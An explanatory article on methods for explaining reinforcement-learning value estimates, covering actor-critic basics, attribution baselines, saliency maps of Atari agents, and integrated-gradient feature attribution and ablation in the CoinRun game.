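# Explaining learned value estimates by input features, concepts and counterfactual states

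## What a value estimate is and what it would mean to explain one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on (a video game, a chess board, a robot's surroundings) is called its environment. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. The agent is never told which action was right, so it has to learn from the rewards alone, which may arrive long after the actions that earned them.

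Many agents deal with delayed reward by learning to predict how much reward is still to come. The prediction usually comes from a neural network that outputs a single number for each state. An operator who sees that number fall knows that predicted reward has dropped, but not which part of the state caused this. Several families of methods try to explain why. One motive is safety. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) argue that nobody can guarantee an agent's safe behaviour without understanding how it perceives its environment.

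### Returns and values

The quantity to predict is the return, the sum of all rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Suppose γ is 0.9, the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 5, and all later rewards are 0. The return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05, compared with an undiscounted sum of 6.

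A return belongs to one run of events. The value function averages over all the runs that could follow from a state:

$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

Here π is the policy, the rule, often probabilistic, that the agent uses to pick actions. If the agent in the example misses the last reward half the time, returns of 5.05 and 1 are equally likely, and the value of the state is 3.025. A policy that collected that reward more often would give the same state a higher value.

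Outside small environments, nobody can compute the value function exactly, so a network approximates it from experience. The network's output for a state is a value estimate, and it can be wrong. Explaining why certain situations lead to reward under a certain policy explains the value function, but an explanation of a value estimate must cover what the network computes, including its mistakes.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, make a related distinction between an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. A feature of the state can matter a great deal to a prediction without affecting behaviour. In their example, a self-driving vehicle navigates by road signs that show a direction and a distance, following the directions and ignoring the distances. The distances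 have no effect on where the vehicle goes or how far it travels, but they would help someone predict the rest of the journey.

A value estimate also combines several quantities, such as the probability of a reward and the delay before it, into one number. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of every level. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, so the value of a state is the discounted probability that the agent will finish the level. With the paper's discount factor of 0.999 per step and the bonus counted as 1, a coin that the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps is worth about 0.90, and so is a coin one step away that the agent has a 90% chance of reaching. The two situations need quite different explanations, but a reader cannot tell them apart from the value alone.

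### The critic and the actor

The network that produces value estimates is called the critic, and the one that chooses actions is called the actor. They are trained together, and the critic is used mainly to help train the actor.

The critic learns from what happened after each state. The simplest target for its estimate is the return that followed, but returns vary widely from run to run. Many methods therefore use bootstrapping, which counts only a few real rewards and replaces the rest with the critic's own estimate of a later state. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a one-step example in which the critic's estimate is 3.0 for the current state and 4.0 for the next, the reward is 1.0, and γ is 0.9. The target is 1.0 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 4.6. Training reduces the squared difference between estimate and target, which raises the estimate from 3.0 toward 4.6.

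The same gap of 1.6 trains the actor. It is positive because things turned out better after the action than the critic predicted, so the update makes that action more likely in that state. A negative gap makes the action less likely. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that training on the gap works better than training on raw returns because subtracting a prediction that depends only on the state makes the update much less noisy without changing its average. *Le Critique* (2026) similarly describes value functions as a way to predict returns without the computation and noise of playing out many futures.

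This procedure doesn't specify which parts of the state the critic should rely on. The training loss measures only the gap between estimate and target in states that the agent visited. Any pattern that predicts reward in those states will reduce the loss, even if it has nothing to do with how the reward is produced, and this causes most of the difficulties in explaining critics.

In practice, the actor and critic are often one network with two outputs. The agents of Mnih and colleagues typically used a stack of image-processing layers that ended in a probability for each action and one number for the value. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) uses the same design for Atari games, with n + 1 units in the last layer, one for each of the n possible actions and one for the critic. The CoinRun network ends in ten units, nine for the actions and one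 for the value.

Sharing layers between the actor and the critic saves computation. But as Bista notes, the actor needs features that help it choose between actions while the critic needs features that help it predict returns, and the two training signals can change the shared layers in conflicting ways. An explanation of "the network" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether it explains the actor's output or the critic's.

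### Agents without a separate critic

Some agents learn a number for each action instead of one for the state. The action value q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The advantage of an action is the amount by which its action value exceeds the value of the state, which gives the identity

$$q(s, a) = v(s) + A(s, a)$$

The advantages average to zero under the agent's own policy, because the state's value is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action.

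Suppose three actions have values 5, 3 and 1. If an agent picks among them at random, the state's value is 3 and the actions' advantages are 2, 0 and −2. If the agent always takes the best action, the state's value is 5 and the advantages are 0, −2 and −4.

A deep Q-network, an early and influential kind of Atari agent, learns only action values and takes the action with the highest one. One can still recover a state value from these, but separating it from the advantages takes care. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) built a network with one stream for the state value and another for the advantages, which are added to give the action values. They point out that the sum does not determine its parts, since adding 10 to the state value and subtracting 10 from every advantage leaves the action values unchanged. To fix this,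 they subtract the mean advantage inside the network. This makes training more stable, but the "value" stream now outputs the average of the action values. In the example above that would be 3, even for the agent whose state is really worth 5. An explanation of that stream therefore explains a slightly different quantity from the value function.

Some agents have no value estimate to explain. Bista describes how some current methods for training language models sample several answers to one prompt and compare each answer's reward with the group's average, which removes the need for a critic. *Le Critique* notes that methods without a separate value model avoid the burden of maintaining one and often perform better where the critic would fit poorly.

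### Why a single number needs a reference point

Researchers developed most explanation methods for classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. One can explain why a classifier labelled a picture "cat" by looking for whatever moved its score across the boundary between "cat" and "not cat", but a value estimate of 0.7 has no such boundary to provide a contrast.

In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, a review of methods for explaining networks that predict quantities, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) conclude that asking why a network predicted a value requires a reference value to compare it with. They give the example of an auction where one bidder offers 1,100 and another 900, so the item sells for 1,100. If the question is why the price is 1,100 rather than zero, both bidders share the credit roughly equally, since either would have pushed the price above zero.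 Now suppose the bids are the same but the seller will not accept less than 1,000. If the question is why the price is 1,100 rather than 1,000, the only sensible answer is the first bidder.

The reference point is usually called the baseline, though the literature on training agents also uses that word for something else, the prediction subtracted from the return. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution, relative to a baseline input, as a list of numbers giving each input feature's contribution to the output. They reason that people who blame an event on a cause are already comparing it with what would have happened without the cause. In the methods they favour, the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

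An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a critic's estimate is 0.5 + 0.3 × (keys held) − 0.1 × (steps to the exit). In a state with two keys and four steps to go, the estimate is 0.7.

| Baseline | Estimate at baseline | Credit to keys | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No keys, zero steps | 0.5 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Average state: one key, six steps | 0.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

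Both rows are valid and add up correctly. Distance contributes negatively in the first row and positively in the second because being four steps away is worse than standing at the exit but better than the average. A method that reported only the critic's sensitivity, or how fast the estimate changes with each feature, would need no baseline and would give 0.3 and −0.1 in every state, but it would not account for the 0.7.

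For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black image as the baseline, because an object classifier's scores for it are close to zero. It is less obvious how to interpret a critic's estimate for a black frame. Hilton and colleagues use a hidden layer with all its units set to zero as the baseline, and report that the estimate there is of the same order as the average estimate. Beechey and colleagues use the prediction when no features are known. Anyone comparing results from two methods should first check that they share a baseline.

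Even with a fixed baseline, two methods can divide the credit differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, the baseline is 0 for both, and the actual input is 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that their method credits the first feature with the whole rise, while averaging over the orders in which the features could change (the idea behind Shapley values) gives each feature half. They call the preference between the two somewhat subjective, which seems right.

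Explanations can also use concepts or counterfactual states. A pixel means little by itself, and people would often prefer an explanation based on concepts, which are properties of a state that humans can name and compute, such as the balance of material in chess. A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict a concept from a network's internal activations, to test whether the concept can be read from them. A counterfactual state is a state altered in a limited way to see how the estimate responds.

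### Drivers and correlates

Every CoinRun level ends with a coin, and Hilton and colleagues mention that long walls also appear at the end of every level. Value estimates should rise when either comes into view. Suppose a critic responds only to the coin. The coin is then a driver of the estimate, because removing it and leaving everything else in place would change the estimate. The wall is a correlate. It appears with the coin, and so with high estimates, but removing it would not change the estimate. A different critic could be nearly as accurate by responding only to the wall, in which case the wall would be the driver and the coin the correlate.

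So "driver" describes what the network computes, and a driver need not cause reward. A wall, for example, can drive a critic's estimate even though walls earn the agent nothing. Whether something is a driver can also depend on the rest of the state. In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, an agent can collect a diamond only if it carries an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues reason that a critic that had merely associated diamonds with reward would raise its estimate whenever a diamond appeared, while one that had learned the rule would raise it substantially only when the agent could mine the diamond. For the second critic, the diamond is a driver in some states and nearly irrelevant in others.

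The central question about all the methods is whether they find the features that drive an estimate or features that merely correlate with it. Many of them use states as they naturally occur, where drivers and correlates appear together, so a statistical fit between high estimates and long walls will look excellent whichever of the two critics produced the data. There is also some dispute about how much credit a correlate should get. Beechey and colleagues discuss the simplest case, a function of two features that returns the first. If the features are correlated, the second carries information about the first, and one standard way of computing attributions gives it credit for that, while another gives it none.

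The obvious test is to draw the wall without the coin and run the critic again, but the game never produces such a level. A network's response to an input unlike anything in its training may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the absence of the coin. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this concern about altered images in general, and found no empirical test that could separate the effects of unnatural inputs from those of a misbehaving network or a misbehaving explanation method.

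## Saliency maps of the critic and how they differ from maps of the actor

One way to test whether part of an input affects a value estimate is to change that part slightly and see whether the estimate changes. A saliency map shows the results of many such tests as an image, with the most influential regions brightest.

The argument for trusting these maps is that a trained critic is a fixed function of its input, so if changing some pixels changes the output, the output depends on those pixels. For the CoinRun critic that responds only to the coin, the long wall would stay dark on the map. The alterations are also small, so the altered frames stay fairly close to the training frames. Making a map requires access to the network but no retraining or labelling.

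Papers on saliency often describe a network as "attending to" or "looking at" a region, which means only that the network's output is sensitive to changes there.

### The gradient of a value estimate

The simplest map shows the derivative of the estimate with respect to each pixel. If x is the image and δ a small change to it, then

$$V(x + \delta) \approx V(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

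If a pixel has a derivative of 0.5, brightening it by 0.02 raises the estimate by about 0.01. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, gives the derivatives for all pixels in one backward pass, so a gradient map takes little more computation than running the network once.

Wang and colleagues took this technique from work on image classifiers and applied it to the two streams of their dueling network. They computed the absolute gradient |∇V(s)| for the value stream and |∇A(s, a*)| for the advantage stream, where a* is the action with the highest advantage. They show results for two frames of Enduro, a racing game in which the agent must overtake other cars without hitting them. In the frame with no cars close ahead, the value stream was sensitive to the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score display, while the advantage stream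 was sensitive to very little. In the other frame, a car was directly in front, and the advantage stream responded to it.

Their explanation is that steering hardly matters on an empty road, whereas a car on the horizon can affect later rewards whatever the agent does now. The identity q = v + A suggests that such differences should be common. A feature that improves the prospects of every action equally changes the value but none of the advantages. The reverse also happens. Moving a coin from three steps to the agent's left to three steps to its right may leave the value unchanged but reverse the best action. The score display is a real example of a feature that influences the value estimate without causing reward.

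Two frames from one game are little more than an illustration. Gradient maps also have weaknesses. A derivative describes the response to a tiny change, so if an estimate has levelled off near its maximum because the coin is very close, the coin can be dark on the map even though removing it would lower the estimate sharply. Integrated gradients, explained in the next section, address this. Greydanus and colleagues also argue that the change that increases an output fastest need not correspond to anything physical and tends to turn a game frame into something that no longer resembles one. They say this is why gradient maps are hard to read.

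### Blurring one region at a time

Their alternative is to make a visible change to a small region and run the network again. For one frame of an Atari game, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the network on the frame and record the value estimate.
2. Make a blurred copy of the whole frame, using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels.
3. Pick a location (i, j) and build a mask M that is strongest there and fades with distance, following a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
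4. Mix the original frame I with the blurred copy A, using the mask to set the proportions at each pixel: I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M, where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.
5. Run the network on the mixed frame, leaving all earlier frames as they were, and record the new estimate.
6. Score the location by half the squared difference between the two estimates.
7. Repeat at every fifth pixel across and down, then enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the frame.

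The score in step 6 is

$$S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2$$

The network's input is 80 by 80 pixels, so a map takes 256 altered frames. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because a grey square would add edges and colours that the network might respond to. Blurring the ball in Pong mostly makes its position less certain.

The two kinds of map are related because, when the blur is slight, the change in the estimate is approximately the gradient multiplied by the change in the frame, ∇V · (I′ − I). The blur method therefore measures sensitivity in one visually meaningful direction, and Greydanus and colleagues suspect that this is why their maps are easier to read.

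Blurring cannot show the importance of empty space, though. In the middle of a large patch of uniform colour, the blurred copy is identical to the original, so the score is zero. Empty sky where an enemy might appear therefore scores zero, however much an enemy there would change the estimate. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) concludes that maps of this type show sensitivity only to the particular perturbation that produced them. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, object that rules such as a fixed blur explore few of the possible changes and are not guaranteed to find the set of pixels that matters. For instance, if a critic has two redundant cues, blurring either one alone may not change its estimate.

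The actor's map uses the same altered frames but a different output:

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

Here π_u is the list of logits, the raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities. The formula squares the change in each logit and adds the results. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities.

Both formulas discard the sign of the change. Suppose the estimate is 2.0, blurring a dangerous bullet raises it to 2.4, and blurring an easy target lowers it to 1.6. Both regions score 0.08, so the threat and the opportunity look identical on the map. Squaring also exaggerates contrast, since a change half as large gets a quarter of the score.

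The actor's and critic's scores are also on different scales. A value estimate is in units of discounted reward, while logits have no fixed zero. For example, a blur that adds 1 to each of four logits leaves the action probabilities unchanged but gives an actor score of 2. Greydanus and colleagues' published code for a Breakout figure multiplies the actor's scores by 200 and the critic's by 100 before display. For the gradient maps shown alongside, the factors are 1 and 15. The relative brightness of the two colours therefore does not show which output is more sensitive to a region.

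Wang and colleagues found that in the game Seaquest, an agent's average state value was about 15, while the values of its best and second-best actions differed by only about 0.04 on average. A change of that size could reverse the agent's choice of action yet barely show on a saliency map of the state value.

### What the maps of Atari agents showed

Greydanus and colleagues trained actor-critic agents on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders for 40 million frames each, until they played well above human baselines. They overlaid saliency maps on videos of play, with the actor's in blue and the critic's in red. They report that the regions most salient to the actor were generally very different from those most salient to the critic.

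In Space Invaders, the two maps differed partly in timing. The actor's map highlighted an alien while the critic's map still highlighted the area around one the agent had recently destroyed. After the agent fired, the new target lit up on the critic's map. Greydanus and colleagues interpret this as the critic anticipating a reward, which is plausible because the agent must choose a target before it shoots and is rewarded only when the shot lands. But the saliency score is squared, so it would look the same whether blurring the alien raised or lowered the value estimate. The signed difference, which the procedure already computes, would have been better evidence.

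Strong Breakout agents dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall so that the ball bounces around above the bricks and scores rapidly. The critic's map showed little, even at likely tunnel sites, until shortly before the tunnelling began. Twenty frames later the far left of the wall was bright, and it stayed bright for the next 70 frames. The actor's map centred on the ball and the paddle. This is the clearest case of the two outputs depending on different things, since the paddle's next movement depends on where the ball is, while the coming reward depends on whether there will soon be a gap in the bricks.

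The team also saved copies of each network every ten million frames during training and compared their maps on the same frames. In Breakout, the early maps were unfocused. Later, the critic's map was bright at the tunnel's corner, while the actor's was bright at the ball and paddle. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents were sensitive mainly to the shield in front of their ship and seemed to be firing upward without aiming. Fully trained agents were sensitive to individual targets, including the high-value ship at the top of the screen. The maps changed less in Pong. In a blog post about the work, Greydanus (2017) writes that sensitivity was at first spread evenly over the ball and both paddles, and that the agent later stopped being sensitive to the opponent's paddle during winning shots.

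Saliency maps are also easy to over-interpret. In Pong, as the ball approached, the map was bright at the agent's own paddle and nearly dark at the ball. Greydanus and colleagues infer that the agent had little need to monitor the ball, because its movements and the opponent's are fully predictable. However, these networks carry a memory from frame to frame, and the procedure blurs only the latest frame. An output could therefore depend heavily on the ball's course but respond little to the blur if the memory already held that information. When the team shrank the contents of the memory by 1%, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call this result preliminary because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

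All these findings come from people watching videos of a few agents. Greydanus and colleagues made videos of three episodes of 2,000 frames each and noted what stood out. They also ran one test with a known answer. They added pixels to the top of the screen that revealed an expert agent's next move, and trained new agents to predict that move. Control agents got random pixels instead. The two kinds of agent played indistinguishably, but the maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints. Among 31 students who watched the videos, the share who identified the control agent as more robust was 35.5% without the maps and 58.1% with them.

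This is good evidence for the actor's maps but much weaker evidence for the critic's, because the agents were learning to predict actions. An equivalent test for the critic would add a pixel that reveals the coming return and check whether the critic's map highlights it. The team's study of weak agents did not examine the critic. One of those agents played Enduro badly, and its actor was sensitive to the distant mountains when it should have been tracking a nearby car. So the division in Wang and colleagues' frames, with the horizon highlighted for the value and the nearest car for the action, depends on the agent having learned to play.

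### Later comparisons of the two outputs

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) applied the blur method to an agent with built-in attention, a component that weights parts of the image before the rest of the network uses them. The policy was sensitive to the path the agent was about to follow, while the value estimate was sensitive to possible paths further into the future. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that produces one attention map for its policy and another for its value. These maps require attention to be built into the agent, so they can't explain a critic that was trained without it.

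Little work from 2025 and 2026 maps critics separately from actors. Some recent methods, such as that of Zuo and colleagues, explain only the chosen action. The most careful recent study of saliency during training, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025), doesn't separate the two outputs, because it measures relevance through a layer that the actor and critic share. It quantifies each object's relevance by adding up the relevance of its pixels. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the total in agents that learn only action values, and about 20% in actor-critic agents. Changing the bricks' colour ruined the play of the action-value agents but didn't harm that of the actor-critic agents. Beylier and colleagues trace the difference partly to the stored experience from which the action-value agents learned,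 so it may not be related to the brick wall on the critic's map in the earlier study.

The main exception is a short analysis by Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*. Their agents played Starpilot, a shooting game with small, fast projectiles, at several image resolutions. For each frame, they computed one map from the absolute gradient of the value estimate and another from the absolute gradient of the log-probability of an action. They rescaled each map to 0–1 and measured the share of pixels below 0.1. A high share means the sensitivity is concentrated in a small area.

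The critic's maps covered large parts of the scene, and their concentration barely changed with resolution. For one of the two network designs, the actor's maps narrowed as resolution increased. The share of pixels below the threshold rose from about 0.72 to 0.82, leaving mainly the agent, nearby enemies and projectiles. The other design's actor maps stayed diffuse on unfamiliar levels.

Trumpp and colleagues say the critic's broad maps are expected because a value is a global assessment of the state. They didn't test that explanation, and a critic that relied on irrelevant scenery would also produce broad maps. Results in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) give some reason to take this possibility seriously. When the actor and critic had separate networks, the critic's hidden features held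 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than a shared network's did, and the actor's held 20% less. Recognising the level helps the critic predict the return, and the background can be enough to recognise it. These measurements also support the general expectation that the two maps should differ, although information about the value itself increased in both networks, by 41% for the critic and 37% for the actor.

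Poupart (2025), in *TDHook*, compared signed gradients on a single chess position where Black can force checkmate in two moves. The network outputs a preference for each move and the probability of winning. The gradient of the preference for the best move was positive at the rook and bishop that deliver the mate and negative at White's king. The gradient of the probability of winning was positive at Black's attacking pieces and negative at Black's king and pawn, which Poupart describes as weak points.

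The gradient was also strongly positive at White's queen. Taken literally, this means that a stronger signal for the enemy queen would raise Black's chances, the opposite of what a chess player would expect. Poupart attributes this to a knight that can capture the queen. That may be right, but removing the knight and recomputing the gradient would have tested it. Poupart grants that these maps have limited predictive power.

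## Attribution through hidden features: the CoinRun study

A saliency map shows which parts of an image a value estimate is sensitive to, but not what the network detected there. If an enemy overlaps an obstacle, the location alone doesn't show which one lowered the estimate. *Understanding RL Vision* therefore divides the estimate among hidden features instead of pixels. To play CoinRun well, a network has to detect coins and hazards somewhere between the image and the value estimate. If one layer does most of this detection, the estimate can be split among the objects that the layer detects.

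The hazards in CoinRun are stationary buzzsaws, enemies that move left and right, and lava. The network receives a single frame of 64 by 64 pixels and has no memory, so the game shows the agent's speed as two grey squares in the top left corner. The frame passes through five convolutional layers, each of which tests every position for the same set of patterns. Hilton and colleagues work with the third layer, which has 32 channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers recording how strongly one pattern appears at each position.

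The researchers found the other layers much harder to interpret. Earlier ones seemed to hold mostly memorised arrangements of colours, and later ones held mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. The third layer is clear partly because the researchers adapted a standard network, cutting its convolutional layers from 12 to 5. With 12, the object detectors were spread over several layers and mixed with less interpretable features. An ordinary critic may therefore not have a layer this easy to interpret.

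### Integrated gradients for a hidden layer

Let A be the part of the network that turns a frame x into the activations of the chosen layer, and F the part that turns those activations into a value estimate. Then

$$V(x) = F(A(x))$$

A simple attribution multiplies each activation by the derivative of F with respect to that activation. This has the same weakness as a gradient map. Suppose the layer had a single unit that detects coins, with activation a and F(a) = 0.5 + 0.4 × min(a, 1), and that a nearby coin sets a to 2. The estimate is 0.9, but F is flat above a = 1, so the derivative is zero and the coin gets no credit.

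Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, avoids this by adding up the sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the actual activations. Hilton and colleagues use a straight path that starts with every activation at zero and scales them all up together. A number α between 0 and 1 marks the position on the path, where the activations are αA(x). By the chain rule, the estimate changes along the path at the rate

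$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\alpha A(x)) = \sum_k A_k(x)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}(\alpha A(x))$$

where k runs over every channel at every position. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$V(x) - F(0) = \sum_k A_k(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}(\alpha A(x))\,d\alpha$$

Each term in the sum is the attribution of one hidden unit, and the terms add up to the difference between the estimate and the baseline. In the coin example, the derivative is 0.4 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average, 0.2, multiplied by the activation of 2 gives 0.4, which is the rise from 0.5 to 0.9. In practice, the team approximates the integral with the derivatives at ten evenly spaced points, so the attributions add up to the difference only approximately.

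Because the attributions are additive, one can sum them over a region of the screen or over a channel. Hilton and colleagues describe positive attributions as good news, meaning features that raise the predicted chance of reaching the coin, and negative ones as bad news. The attributions are relative to an all-zero baseline, and the choice of baseline can visibly affect the result. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) applied integrated gradients to the pixel inputs of simulated robot arms and found that a black baseline left artefacts in the maps that an average image did not.

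### From channels to coins and buzzsaws

Thirty-two maps per frame are too many to read, so the team condenses them with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of non-negative numbers as combinations of a few recurring patterns. They sample a few thousand frames from play and compute the attributions for each. These go into a table M with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. NMF then finds two smaller non-negative tables whose product is close to M:

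$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of H is a direction, a fixed weighting of the 32 channels, and W gives the amount of each direction at each position. If two channels usually received credit together in a 2 to 1 ratio, NMF could combine them into one direction with those weights. Attributions can be negative, which NMF doesn't allow, so the team puts the positive and negative parts in separate rows of the input matrix.

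One can also apply NMF to the activations, but this finds whatever the layer responds to, whether or not the response affects the value estimate. With 16 directions, it produced features for coins and buzzsaws, but also for the ends of platforms, the edges of boxes and the edge of the screen. Applying NMF to the attributions with only four directions gave one feature each for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Hilton and colleagues give each direction a colour and overlay the attributions on the frame, so a viewer can see which kind of object raised or lowered the estimate and where it was.

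For each direction, the software collects the patches of game frames that activate it most strongly, and a researcher uses them to name the feature. These patches are extreme examples and can mislead. One of the 16 activation-based directions had buzzsaws in all its strongest examples, but it often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby, so the researchers labeled it "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The coin feature also responded to the painted speed signal when the agent was running right at full speed.

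Most of the directions were close to single channels, so NMF was mainly selecting the channels that mattered. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a similar result for a box-pushing puzzle. The paper applied sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of a few learned features, to a network with 32 units per square. Every interpretable feature found this way was already present in a single channel. For features related to the agent's moves, the autoencoders scored an average of 5.9% lower than the channels on a standard measure of accuracy against the true labels. Small game-playing networks may be unusually easy to interpret channel by channel.

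The attributions were also sparse. In one frame that the team chose as an illustration, ten combinations of position and feature accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. Most attributions had the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies. The exceptions probably arose because features that occur together can share credit in odd ways.

### Two hallucinations

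The method is most persuasive when it explains errors. To find candidates, Hilton and colleagues searched for moments when the game went much better or worse than the critic had predicted. Their measure, generalised advantage estimation, is a weighted sum of the one-step gaps between what the critic predicted and what followed. If an estimate jumps from 95% to 98% and returns to 95% on the next step, it produces a gap of about +3 points and then one of about −3 points, even though nothing important has happened in the game.

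They found one such jump, from 95% to 98% for a single step. They traced it by attribution to the coin feature, which had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. In another case, the estimate dropped from 94% to 85% for one step. The buzzsaw feature had responded to the grey-blue agent crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the larger negative attribution was at the agent. They call these errors hallucinations. Both were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

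In the second case, a pixel map would have been much less useful than the hidden features, which suggested a specific hypothesis about what went wrong. The map might well have been bright around the agent, but that is common in ordinary frames too and would not have pointed to a buzzsaw.

It is still a hypothesis. The study could have tested it directly by repainting the background shape or changing the agent's colour and running the critic again, but it reports no such check. Hilton and colleagues also warn that attributions are strangest in unusual frames. In the buzzsaw case, most features had both substantial positive and substantial negative attributions, and in such frames a large part of the total often falls outside the NMF directions. They have no good explanation for this. The method is therefore least dependable in the frames that someone investigating an error would most want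 to examine.

### Removing a feature from the network

To test the features more rigorously, the team edited the network's weights to make the agent "blind" to buzzsaws, and separately to enemies moving left. If v is the direction of the unwanted feature, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes the part of any activation vector that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Multiplying the next layer's weights by P means that everything after the third layer runs as if the feature were never active. Since the directions were close to single channels, the edit amounts roughly to disconnecting one channel.

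The team then ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed. They also ran the original network on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws, to test how an agent would do without seeing them.

| Network | Failed on a buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
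| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and did not make other kinds of failure more common. The enemy edit was a little less specific, since it also raised failures on enemies moving right from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can change direction, which may explain this. These are strong results for a method of explanation, because if a label merely described a correlate, there would be no reason to expect that deleting the feature would cause collisions with that object and hardly any others.

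However, the edit raised buzzsaw failures by only 12.39 percentage points, compared with 31.83 points when the buzzsaws were made invisible, so it reproduced about 39% of the effect of invisibility. By repeating the procedure, the team reached about 50% but could go no further without harming the agent's other abilities. They conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. One candidate is the "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" direction, though the information could also be spread thinly over many channels.

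The 39% may understate the feature's share of all buzzsaw detection. A buzzsaw stays on the screen for many frames, and the agent may need to detect it in only a few of them to jump in time. The agent could therefore still avoid most buzzsaws after an edit that removed most of the information about them in each frame.

Another limitation, more important for explaining critics, is that the team chose the features by their effect on the value estimate but judged the edits by the agent's collisions, which depend on the actor. The actor and critic outputs both use the third layer, so the edit removed the feature from both. The collisions show that the actor relied on the feature, but not how much the critic's estimate changed. The actor's behavior and the critic's estimate can differ. The same agent later turned out to run past a coin that had been moved from its usual place, even though the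 attributions show coins raising the value estimate.

It would have been easy to measure the critic's response by running the original and edited networks on the same frames and comparing the change in the estimate with the attribution to the missing feature. Even an accurate attribution need not match that change exactly, because when features are redundant, it divides the credit among them and doesn't measure the effect of removing one. Suppose two units both detect buzzsaws and F = 0.9 − 0.3 × min(1, a₁ + a₂). When both activations are 1, the estimate is 0.6, and integrated gradients assigns −0.15 to each unit. Deleting either unit leaves the estimate at 0.6 because the other still detects the buzzsaw. Redundant detectors like these would be consistent with the partial blindness in the experiment.

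### The diversity hypothesis

CoinRun generates each level at random, and Hilton and colleagues suspected that this was why they could find object detectors. A network trained on a few levels can memorise them, but one that is always trained on new levels has to learn features that generalise. Their diversity hypothesis is that networks tend to develop interpretable features of a certain kind when training contains enough variety of that kind, and tend not to otherwise. This fits the pattern across layers, since CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has only a few visual patterns and simple rules of motion.

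To test it, they trained two networks on each of several fixed sets of levels, from 100 to 100,000. Two researchers then independently scored eight features from each network. A feature scored well if it consistently focused on the same objects and if its effect on the value made sense. The averages over the two networks, and for the scores also over the two researchers, were as follows:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of scores |
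|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 3.75–52.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10–21.25% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 53.75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70–96.25% |

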